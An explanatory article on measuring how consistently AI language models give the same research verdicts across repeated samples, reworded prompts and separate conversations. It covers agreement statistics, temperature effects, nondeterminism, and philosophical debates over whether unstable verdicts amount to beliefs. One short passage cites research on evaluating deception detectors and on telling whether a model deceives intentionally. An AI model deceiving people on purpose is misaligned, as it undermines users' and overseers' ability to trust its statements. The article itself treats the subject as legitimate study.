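# Stability of an AI system's research views across samples, prompts and conversations

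## What stability means and how it is measured

The stability of an AI system's research views is the degree to which the system gives the same answer to a research question when someone repeats it, rewords it, or asks it in a different conversation. The systems covered here are large language models, which produce text piece by piece and which people consult on questions of judgment as well as fact. Work on the subject borrows much of its method from psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational testing, where researchers have long tried to separate a person's lasting traits from the chance effects of taking one version of a test on one occasion.

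Suppose a team working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, has money for one of two experiments. Experiment A would plant a hidden goal in a model and test whether auditors can find it. Experiment B would compare two ways of training a model to admit its mistakes. The team describes both to an AI system and asks which to run next, using the same prompt in ten fresh conversations. The system picks A in seven conversations and B in three. The team then lists B first and asks which experiment "should have priority", without changing the experiments or the evidence about them. This time the system picks A in only three conversations out of ten.

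Each of those twenty replies contains a verdict, which is a system's answer on one occasion to a question that calls for judgment. A view would be a lasting disposition to give the same verdict and to reason and act on it. Verdicts can be counted even though it is disputed whether AI systems have views in this sense.

The team has a practical reason to count them. Conceptual research often has no answer key, and even running Experiment A would not show what the team would have learned from B. If the team follows the system's advice, it practises deference, which means acting on a verdict it cannot fully check. People in that position look for signs of good judgment that they can assess without an answer key. Stability is among the easiest to measure, since it only requires asking more questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues,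 2026) tests AI graders (models that score other texts) in two steps. It first checks whether a grader's scores stay stable under small edits to the prompt, which requires no human ratings, and compares the grader with people only if the grader passes.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and starts again. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Written out, with s for a token's score and T for the temperature:

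probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose a single token determines the verdict, and that at temperature 1 "A" has probability 0.7 and "B" 0.3. The probability of "A" rises to 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.2, and falls to 0.60 at temperature 2, although the model's scores for the tokens stay the same. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) treats a change of temperature as effectively a change of language model, and mentions that a model asked for the capital of Scotland might write "Glasgow" instead of its usual "Edinburgh" purely because of random sampling.

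In practice, a verdict seldom depends on one token. Many current systems write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, sometimes a very long one, and they sample every token in it. A reply that happens to start with the cost of the two experiments may go on to favour B, while one that starts with how much we could learn from each may favour A.

The probabilities of a model's possible answers depend on all the text that precedes them, including the order of the options and the exact verb in the question. Asking the same question again samples from the same probabilities, while rewording it changes them. Repeating a single prompt can therefore reveal variation due to sampling, but not variation due to changes in the prompt.

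### Three kinds of stability, and coherence

A view has *sampling stability* if the system gives the same verdict when it receives the identical prompt again in a fresh conversation. It has *wording stability* if the verdict stays the same when the phrasing, the answer format or the order of the options changes but the question does not. It has *conversational stability* if the verdict stays the same when the prompt gains earlier messages, an assigned role ("you are a sceptical reviewer") or pushback from the user, without new evidence. New evidence is excluded because an adviser who hears that another laboratory has already run Experiment B ought to change the recommendation. *LLM Consistency* (Lake, 2026), a survey of the literature, starts from much the same list: asking twice, rephrasing and pushing back.

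*Coherence* is a different property, the logical fit between verdicts on different but related questions. A system that prefers experiment A to B, B to C, and C to A is incoherent, even if it is perfectly stable and gives those three verdicts every time. Coherence can also easily arise by chance. Three experiments allow three pairwise comparisons and so eight possible patterns of preference, only two of which are circular. A system that answered by tossing a coin would therefore look coherent on three out of four such sets, on average.

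The boundary of wording stability is imprecise because someone has to judge whether two prompts ask the same question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how small edits affect test scores, counts an edit as harmless if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. A language model checked 100 samples for each pairing of a test with a type of edit, three expert annotators checked smaller samples of the riskier edits, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The alignment team can't apply this criterion because its questions have no correct answer to hold fixed, so it must rely on its own reading of the prompts. "Run next" and "should have priority" probably mean the same thing, while "which would you fund?" may bring in cost.

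Other researchers allow less variation in wording. Choi and colleagues allow typos, line breaks and synonym swaps, but treat a paraphrase of whole sentences as a new measuring instrument. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires alternative prompts to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. He gave several models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in four wordings that met this requirement, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving one. Counting those replies as wrong would raise the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. A claim that a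 model is sensitive to wording is therefore hard to use without a list of the wordings tested.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the verdict changes between two conditions. If a system answers 50 research questions in two wordings and 15 verdicts change, the flip rate is 30%. Some flips come from sampling alone. Suppose that on one question, the first wording yields verdict A 90% of the time and the second yields it 30% of the time. One reply to each wording will disagree in 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). But two replies to the first wording will disagree 18% of the time, and two replies to the second 42%, an average of 30%. The rewording accounts for the remaining 36 points, which is the square of the gap between the two rates (0.6 × 0.6). Reporting only the 66% therefore overstates the effect of wording, and correcting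 for sampling requires running the same prompt more than once.

*Agreement between repeats* is the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt match. For a verdict with two options, one of which comes up at rate p, it equals p² + (1 − p)². At a true rate of 0.7, two replies agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), compared with 50% if both options were equally likely. Two colleagues who each ask the question once therefore have a 42% chance of getting different advice, even though the system recommends the same option 70% of the time.

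Ten replies give only a rough estimate of the true rate. For a verdict that appears 7 times in 10, Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 89%, so the team cannot rule out that the system leans slightly towards B. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. Even ten identical verdicts in ten tries are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, at which two fresh replies would disagree about 40% of the time. With three or five repeats per question, researchers can learn something about the average over many questions but almost nothing about any one of them.

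Raw agreement has a further weakness when one verdict is common. Imagine a system that looks at 100 research proposals twice and recommends 90 of them each time. Suppose the two runs agree on 88 proposals: 84 that both recommend and 4 that both reject. That looks steady. But two runs that each approved 90% of proposals at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the system achieved:

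kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. If the system had recommended half of the proposals each time with the same 88% agreement, the agreement expected by chance would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. *Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two repeats, missing answers and ordered scales such as ratings from 1 to 5. On the 100 proposals it is 0.34, close to kappa. For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

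Kappa and alpha depend on the set of questions as well as on the system, because they correct for chance agreement, which depends on how the verdicts are distributed across the set. They are useless for a single question. With ten replies to one prompt, the observed and expected disagreement are the same quantity, so alpha is 0 whether the replies split 9 to 1 or 5 to 5, and undefined if all ten agree. A low value may also mean only that the questions were similar. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same problem in a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures whether the items of a checklist rank answers consistently. Zhu simulated an AI grader with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the graded answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A kappa for an AI system's research verdicts should therefore be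 reported with the share of each verdict in the set, so that readers don't mistake an effect of the questions for a property of the system.

Psychometrics has older names for two of these comparisons. *Test-retest reliability* is the agreement between two sittings of the same test, usually expressed as a correlation, and corresponds to resampling a prompt. *Parallel-forms reliability* is the agreement between two versions of a test written to be equivalent, and corresponds to rewording a prompt. Researchers have to wait for people to forget their answers before retesting them, but they can immediately retest a language model that keeps no memory between conversations. This is partly why studies of sampling stability are so easy to run.

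Agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt can be mistaken for stronger evidence than it is. In an early pilot, Zhu had a model grade 20 short answers twice, and the two sets of scores were identical. The test-retest coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been for any grader that repeated its scores, good or bad. He then simulated graders whose scores never vary under a given wording of their instructions but do vary between wordings. Repeating the same wording did not reveal this variance. A design with three wordings recovered it on average, but imprecisely. The design's overall reliability coefficient averaged 0.865, and the 5th and 95th percentiles across single simulated studies were 0.667 and 0.988. Although Zhu simulated only grading, the reasoning applies to any verdict, because it depends only on what the experimenter varied.

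### Dividing the variance

Score a reply as 1 if it answers "yes" to "Should we run A next?" and 0 if it answers "no". A 0-or-1 score with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so at an overall rate of 0.7 the variance is 0.21. That figure is the same whether every wording has a rate of 0.7 or the wordings differ widely. To tell the two situations apart one has to divide the variance into a part within wordings and a part between them:

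total variance = average of p(1 − p) over the wordings + variance of p across the wordings

Suppose the team writes three wordings and repeats each until it knows the rate well.

| Wording | Rate of "yes" | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from the mean of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

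Of the total variance of 0.21, 0.13 lies within wordings and 0.08 between them. Someone who tested only the first wording would see a rate of 0.9 and a modest variance of 0.09, and would conclude that the system favours A fairly firmly. A thousand more repeats of that wording would make them more confident, but they still couldn't detect the variance between wordings.

The same arithmetic shows how to divide a fixed number of calls between wordings and repeats. If V wordings receive R repeats each, the variance of the estimated average rate is the between-wordings part divided by V plus the within-wordings part divided by V × R. (Messing's formula has further terms for test items, models and their interactions.) This example assumes that the team can make 30 calls and that its three wordings are typical of the many it might have used. Thirty repeats of one wording give a standard error of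 0.29, which is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1. The standard error falls to 0.18 with ten repeats of each of three wordings, and to 0.08 with one call on each of thirty wordings. The last design gives the best estimate of the average, but it cannot separate the scatter due to wording from the scatter due to sampling. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and they acknowledge that their figure for the effect of wording is therefore an upper bound, because it includes sampling noise.

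Ignoring the variation between wordings can make confidence intervals less reliable as data accumulate. Messing tested this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, with AI graders scoring the same matches. He computed ordinary 95% intervals from one grader using one wording and checked how often they contained the average over three graders and five wordings. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for one arbitrary set-up. He advises treating intervals that reflect only reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

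How much of the variance comes from wording depends on the task. Romanou and colleagues applied typos, extra spaces, padding characters, added personas and paraphrases to eight standard tests and recorded whether each answer was right. These edits accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) and for more than a quarter in the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) separates the effects of prompt, choice of model and resampling. For the originality of the output, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance, the model for 41% and resampling for 11%. For fluency, meaning the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% and resampling for 34%. The relative importance of prompt and resampling can therefore reverse between two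 measurements of the same kind of task in the same study.

Messing found a much smaller effect of wording. When AI graders rated replies for safety, wording contributed under 0.5% of the variance and the choice of grader 43.8%. His result differs from that of Romanou and colleagues partly because his rewordings were gentler and partly because he divides up the variance of an average over 141 items, where the noise in any single rating nearly cancels out. He notes that repeat noise is large for a single item, though it makes up less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean. Item-level noise is the relevant quantity for someone who defers to a system on one decision, because they receive only one verdict.

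These figures are a limited guide to research verdicts because none of the three studies asked a model open research questions. Romanou and colleagues also score answers only as right or wrong, so a model that switches from one wrong answer to another counts as unchanged. The shares range from under 0.5% to about half, so there is little basis for guessing the figure for a question like the alignment team's without measuring it.

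### What temperature 0 does

Many experimenters set the temperature to 0 so that their results will repeat. In the one-token example, a system that outputs A 70% of the time would then always output A, and so would one that outputs A 51% or 99.9% of the time. This setting, called greedy decoding, always picks the highest-scoring token but doesn't change the model's scores. Messing notes in a footnote that it hides the variation that sampling would show but leaves the model's underlying uncertainty in place.

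When a system reasons at length before answering, greedy decoding can give the same verdict every time even if the system reaches that verdict in only a minority of sampled replies. Suppose a system begins its reasoning about the two experiments with their cost in 40% of replies, with how much they would teach in 30% and with their novelty in 30%. Suppose too that starting with cost always leads to B and the other two starts always lead to A. Sampling then gives A 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always starts with cost, the most likely opening, and so always gives B. Messing cites earlier work by Renze and Guven for this kind of lock-in.

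Temperature 0 also distorts comparisons between wordings, because it exaggerates differences between rates on opposite sides of 0.5 and hides differences between rates on the same side. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which is about values and not research, uses a common design: ten repeats of one standard wording to measure sampling noise, then 30 wordings at temperature 0 to measure sensitivity to the prompt. (It records a system that mostly refuses to answer as unmeasured, which avoids counting refusals as perfect stability.) The alignment team's three wordings had rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. One-token greedy answers would turn these into yes, yes and no, raising the variance between wordings from 0.08 to 0.22. If the third rate were 0.6, all three answers would be yes and the variance would be zero, despite the real difference in rates.

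Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make output repeatable, a model can answer the same prompt differently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open-weight model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the order of addition changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

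*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that differences of this size can change a token only when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined the probabilities directly and found a similar pattern, with numerical noise mattering for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. In a long answer, one early near-tie can be enough to change what follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, tiny rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change accuracy. Fixing the order of addition prevents this and makes an experiment reproducible, but it doesn't widen the gap between two nearly tied verdicts.

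Outside users can no longer choose the temperature for several recent commercial models, which makes the question partly moot. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, states in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, and that a request to Claude Sonnet 5 that includes it will succeed but the setting will have no effect. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message according to which only the default value of 1 is accepted. Rejecting the request is safer than ignoring the setting. If the setting is ignored, an old script that asks for temperature 0 will record one random draw per question without warning, and its author may publish that draw as the model's fixed answer.

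## Whether a verdict that changes with the wording expresses a view

The alignment team's system mostly recommended Experiment A under one wording and Experiment B under another. It may have no view about the two experiments and just produce a recommendation whenever someone asks for one. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the debate over whether language models think to older disagreements about language and cognition. Several accounts of belief nevertheless require beliefs to be stable.

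### The case for stability as a precondition

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to assert it, reason from it and act on it across a range of situations. A colleague who believes that Experiment A should come before Experiment B will say so when asked, budget for A first, and object to a schedule that leaves A until next year. A team that knows what the colleague believes can predict all of this. If a system recommends A under one wording and B under a paraphrase, its first answer doesn't help the team predict its second, let alone how it would draft the budget. On this account, the system has no belief about which experiment should come first.

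Interpretationism is the position that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers adapts this definition to something weaker than belief. A system has a *quasi-belief* that p if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. He leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are also real beliefs. The standard is easy to meet, as he admits, and a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment meets it. But even quasi-beliefs require stability, because an observer can't interpret a system as believing p if it supports p and its opposite equally often.

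Chalmers considers the objection that language models behave too unstably to have quasi-beliefs. He answers that a consistent core is enough, and that a model just lacks quasi-beliefs in the areas where it is inconsistent. A system could therefore have quasi-beliefs about how to train a model and none about which experiment to run next. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that the core is large. He argues that if a single instruction to play a villain inverts a quasi-belief, the term "quasi-belief" describes a prediction fitted to its context rather than a psychological state. The two disagree about how far the instability spreads, but both treat it as evidence against the quasi-belief in question.

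Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) make the same assumption in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, where they state that having a value requires consistency. They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and compared the answers across paraphrases, translations, answer formats and related questions on the same topic. The larger models were fairly consistent on all four, though less so on controversial topics. On a scale where 0 means no change and about 0.46 a complete reversal, the chat version of Llama 3 scored 0 for related questions about women's rights and about 0.4 for those about euthanasia. These scores measure how well answers to different questions cohere, and a person can consistently think euthanasia wrong and still want it legal. The unevenness fits Chalmers's picture of a consistent core with gaps.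 Although the study concerned values, it gives some reason to expect gaps on disputed research questions too.

Whether an inconsistent model is irrational is a separate question. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. The argument above doesn't depend on the answer, because it treats a reversal as a failure of prediction, not as a breach of a norm.

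### People also change their answers

If only stable answers counted as views, many people would not count as having views. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many respondents changed sides from one interview to the next. On one question, about the role of government in housing and electric power, the answers looked as if a minority had firm opinions and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that many people had given an answer only because an interviewer wanted one, and such answers became known as *non-attitudes*.

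John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a kinder explanation in 1992. They argued that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and build an answer on the spot from whichever come to mind. Changing the wording or the preceding question brings different considerations to mind. People whose answers change may therefore know and care a good deal about the issue, but they don't have a finished opinion to report.

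A language model that recommends B when its reasoning opens with cost, and A when it opens with what the team would learn, looks more like Zaller and Feldman's respondent than Converse's. If so, the team could estimate the model's balance of considerations by asking many times in many wordings, and that balance might be worth knowing. A single verdict would still depend on which consideration came up first. The comparison with people shows that perfect stability is too high a bar, but it gives the team no reason to treat one unstable answer as a view, since we don't usually defer to a person's non-attitudes either.

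Moore and colleagues put some of their controversial American topics to 165 people and found the large models at least as consistent as the people. For related questions on one topic, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3. But the method favours the models. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability a model gave to each option, whereas each person gave a single answer. A model that gives "yes" a 60% probability under every wording scores as perfectly consistent, while a person who leans just as weakly will answer "yes" to some wordings and "no" to others. The human figure therefore includes noise that the model figure leaves out, so the comparison doesn't show whether the replies a user receives are steadier than a person's.

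### Separating uncertainty from inconsistency

Verdicts may also split because the question is hard. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, designed a survey to distinguish this from sensitivity to wording. They asked 28 models to choose between two actions in 687 moral scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. They worded each scenario six ways, using three question templates with the actions listed in both orders, and sampled several replies to each wording at temperature 1.

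Their measures rest on entropy, which for two options is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average entropy within each wording measures uncertainty. To measure inconsistency, the researchers calculate how far the answer rates under each wording diverge from the average rate over all wordings, and subtract this divergence from 1 to get *question-form consistency*. If every wording counts equally, the pieces add up:

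entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within wordings + divergence between wordings

This is the entropy version of the division of variance in the previous section. Shi and Scherrer explain how they interpret each combination of uncertainty and consistency in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI. The table applies their interpretations to the alignment team's choice, treating the rates as exact.

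| System | Rate of A when A comes first | Rate of A when B comes first | Entropy within wordings | Consistency | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fixed opinion |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | No strong opinion |
| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hard to interpret, may be responding to the order |
| The team's system | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Mostly uncertain, with some effect of wording |

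The last row has a consistency of 0.88 even though the majority verdict reverses, because the measure compares whole distributions and 70/30 is fairly close to 30/70 on this scale. The coin-tosser's perfect score also means little. With two options the pooled entropy can't exceed 1, and an even split within each wording already reaches that limit, so the score has to be perfect. A consistency score is therefore evidence of an opinion only if the entropy within wordings is low.

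Scherrer and colleagues found that most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some models were uncertain even in clear scenarios, in some cases because of the wording and in others however the question was worded. Four commercial models, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, often had clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios and largely agreed with each other. The survey dates from May 2023 and covers moral choices, so its percentages are of little use for assessing current systems or views about research. The method can be used unchanged, since it requires only two options and a set of wordings.

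### Whether a 60/40 split is a credence

Suppose a system recommends A in 60% of conversations under every wording. It may be 60% confident that A would teach the team more. If so, the split accurately reflects the system's uncertainty and isn't a defect.

The trouble is that a forced choice is a strange way to report a credence. Someone who is 60% confident that A would teach more, and has no other reason to pick B, should pick A every time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a model of choice that makes the relation explicit. They assume that for each case the system has a single hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the chance of its choosing option A is given by

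logit(probability of A) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here α shifts the point at which the system switches between options, and β sets how sharply it switches. The frequency of A equals the credence only if α is 0 and β is 1. If α is 0, a 60/40 split could come from a credence of 0.52 in a decisive system (β = 5) or a credence of 0.79 in an erratic one (β = 0.3).

To test whether the splits reflect credences, the team could take many pairs of experiments and ask the system, in separate conversations, how probable it is that the first would teach more than the second. If the splits do reflect credences, the system should recommend the first experiment more often in pairs where it states a higher probability, although the two percentages need not match. If the splits are noise, how often it recommends the first experiment will have little to do with the probability it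 states.

Smolin and Wilder did something similar with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, three to get a probability in some form and 13 to get a decision. One of the decisions in the third area was which condition to prioritise in a follow-up experiment, which is close to the alignment team's question.

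The researchers then inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the other. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, using a single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy achieved by using all the other answers. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. The strong models also came close to choosing by a threshold, taking one option when z was above it and the other when z was below, whereas weak models switched gradually and noisily. This suggests that when a capable model splits 60/40 on a forced choice, its degree of belief is probably close to the threshold, which may not be near 0.6.

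Calibration compares how often the system chooses an answer with how often that answer is right. The team would group questions with known answers by how often the system chose A, and check, for example, whether A was right in about 60% of the cases where the system chose it 60% of the time. The frequencies also have to vary between questions. A system that chooses A 60% of the time on every question, in a set where A is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question. The team's own question has no known answer, so the team could only check calibration on related questions, such as predictions of results, and hope that it carries over.

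### Reversals that a single belief can explain

Smolin and Wilder's experiment also shows that the case for stability stated above is too strict. Some of their prompts came in matched sets of three. The first told the model to act if the event's probability was above a third, the second made missing a real event twice as bad as raising a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Anyone maximising the expected result should act in all three cases or in none.

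Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three versions, often a higher one for the bet. Such a model, with a degree of belief of 0.4, might act on the plain instruction but decline the bet. Its verdicts on equivalent questions would differ, but an observer who knew both thresholds could predict them from the same degree of belief. The dispositional account therefore requires that answers to different wordings follow from the same underlying state. Identical verdicts are the simplest way to meet this requirement, but differing verdicts can also meet it.

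Not every reversal can be explained this way, because the explanation has to work for wordings that the observer hasn't tried. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model to two versions of the decision and used it to predict the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable AI systems but became much worse for weaker ones. A team that needs a new correction for every paraphrase can't predict the system's verdict on the next one, so it is no better off than if the system had no view.

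The method has been shown to work only for questions about a single yes-or-no fact. Which experiment to run next also depends on cost, on what the team already knows and on what it cares about, so even a system that reasons well may not have a single number behind its answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

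### Whether the view belongs to the model or to one conversation

The discussion so far has assumed that any view would belong to the model itself. Chalmers argues that people talk to a quasi-agent tied to the memory of a single conversation. If so, the team's twenty conversations involved twenty quasi-agents, and the mixed verdicts show disagreement among them, which is no more irrational than disagreement among twenty people. Assigned roles raise the same possibility. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), whose main experiment surveys what models say about the world, describes a persona as a context-dependent configuration of the model's beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports that it is hard to tell whether a prompt makes a model say something it doesn't believe or changes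 what it believes. If a prompt can change beliefs, two contradictory statements in different contexts might both be sincere.

There is some evidence that a model brings part of a belief to every conversation and forms the rest during each one. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. Answers given after one piece were usually best at predicting decisions made after the same piece, but they still had some predictive value for decisions made after another.

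This may be the right description of language models, but it doesn't solve the team's problem. A quasi-agent exists only in the conversation that produced it, and the team has no reason to trust the one it happened to open over the nineteen others. Even within one conversation, a verdict expresses a view only if it stays the same when the question is reworded and guides what the system does later, for example when it drafts the budget. But the model can easily pass that test just by repeating its earlier verdict, which is still in the text.

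### Changes that ought to change the verdict

New evidence should change a recommendation, so stability can be required only under irrelevant changes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that people's beliefs mostly persist from day to day and change fairly predictably when people learn something. They leave open whether a language model must show a similar pattern over time to have beliefs, because philosophers dispute such requirements even for people. The usual candidate is the Bayesian rule for updating on evidence.

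Even the order of the options may be relevant. People often list their favourite first, so a system that picks up on the order is responding to weak evidence about what the team wants, even if the team meant nothing by it. A system can also have a good reason to switch without learning anything new about the world, for example if it thinks for longer and notices that Experiment B would be useless unless A succeeds. A reversal between two wordings is more troubling if neither reply contains a consideration that the other missed.

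A practical test would therefore pair an irrelevant change with a relevant one. The team might swap the order of the experiments in one set of conversations and, in another, mention that a different laboratory has already run A and published the results. A system with a view should ignore the swap and respond to the published results. If it responds to both, its verdict changes too easily, and if it responds to neither, its verdict isn't based on the merits of the experiments.

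### Why stability is not enough

A system's answers can be stable without expressing a view. It might refuse every time to choose between research projects, or end every reply by saying that more evidence is needed. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but say explicitly that it isn't sufficient. A less obvious case is a system that favours whichever option is labelled "A". It would recommend Experiment A in every conversation, whichever experiment was listed first, and the team would notice the bias only if it also swapped the labels.

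Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind face the same difficulty in deciding whether a model deceives people on purpose. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. It may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching it whine many more times won't show which, but seeing whether it stops when the owner is clearly sceptical might. They note that models vary in whether their refusals come from reasoning about the request or are triggered by some feature of the text. They recommend testing models in closely related scenarios where the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

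Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for saying that something inside a model functions as a belief. They apply them to internal representations, which researchers try to read with *probes*, small programs trained to recover information from a model's internal activity. All four are matters of degree:

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model should know the answer, the representation mostly matches the truth.
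- *Coherence*: it obeys logic and probability, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning leaves it unchanged.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Wording stability is only one part of coherence, and even coherence as a whole is not enough to show that a system holds a view. A representation of what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as a representation of what is true. High accuracy on one set of statements is not enough either. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect belief in statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". After they added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth in the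 original sentences.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and observing how the model's output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If pushing that representation towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was relying on the belief. The alignment team probably can't access a commercial system's internals, but it can test for use from outside. For example, it could ask the system for a six-month plan without mentioning the earlier question, then check whether A comes before B and whether the system's reasons match its earlier ones.

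Accuracy is the hardest criterion to apply to research verdicts. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict it to settled facts and exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from the test set, although these are the claims we would most like to know a model's beliefs about. A method that works on claims about capital cities might also work on claims about research priorities, but that depends on uniformity across domains, and they report some weak evidence that current models lack it.

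## Experiments that repeat or reword the question

Most experiments on stability use opinion surveys, which supply hundreds of ready-made questions that call for judgment and have no answer key. Researchers give a model the same survey many times, or change its wording or layout, and count how often the answers change. None of the questions in this section is about which research to do, so the results apply to the alignment team's problem only by analogy.

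### A survey of worldviews, repeated ten times

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models from six companies 42 multiple-choice questions on topics such as human nature, free will and the source of morality, with 119 positions among the answer options. The models ranged from the small GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received every question ten times, each time in a new conversation with the options randomly reordered, and had to choose among them and give its reasons.

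On average, two rounds with the same model led to different choices 13% of the time, compared with 22% for one round each from two different models. The same-model rate was only 5% for Claude Opus 5 but 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash a second time therefore changed the answer almost as often as switching from one typical model to another.

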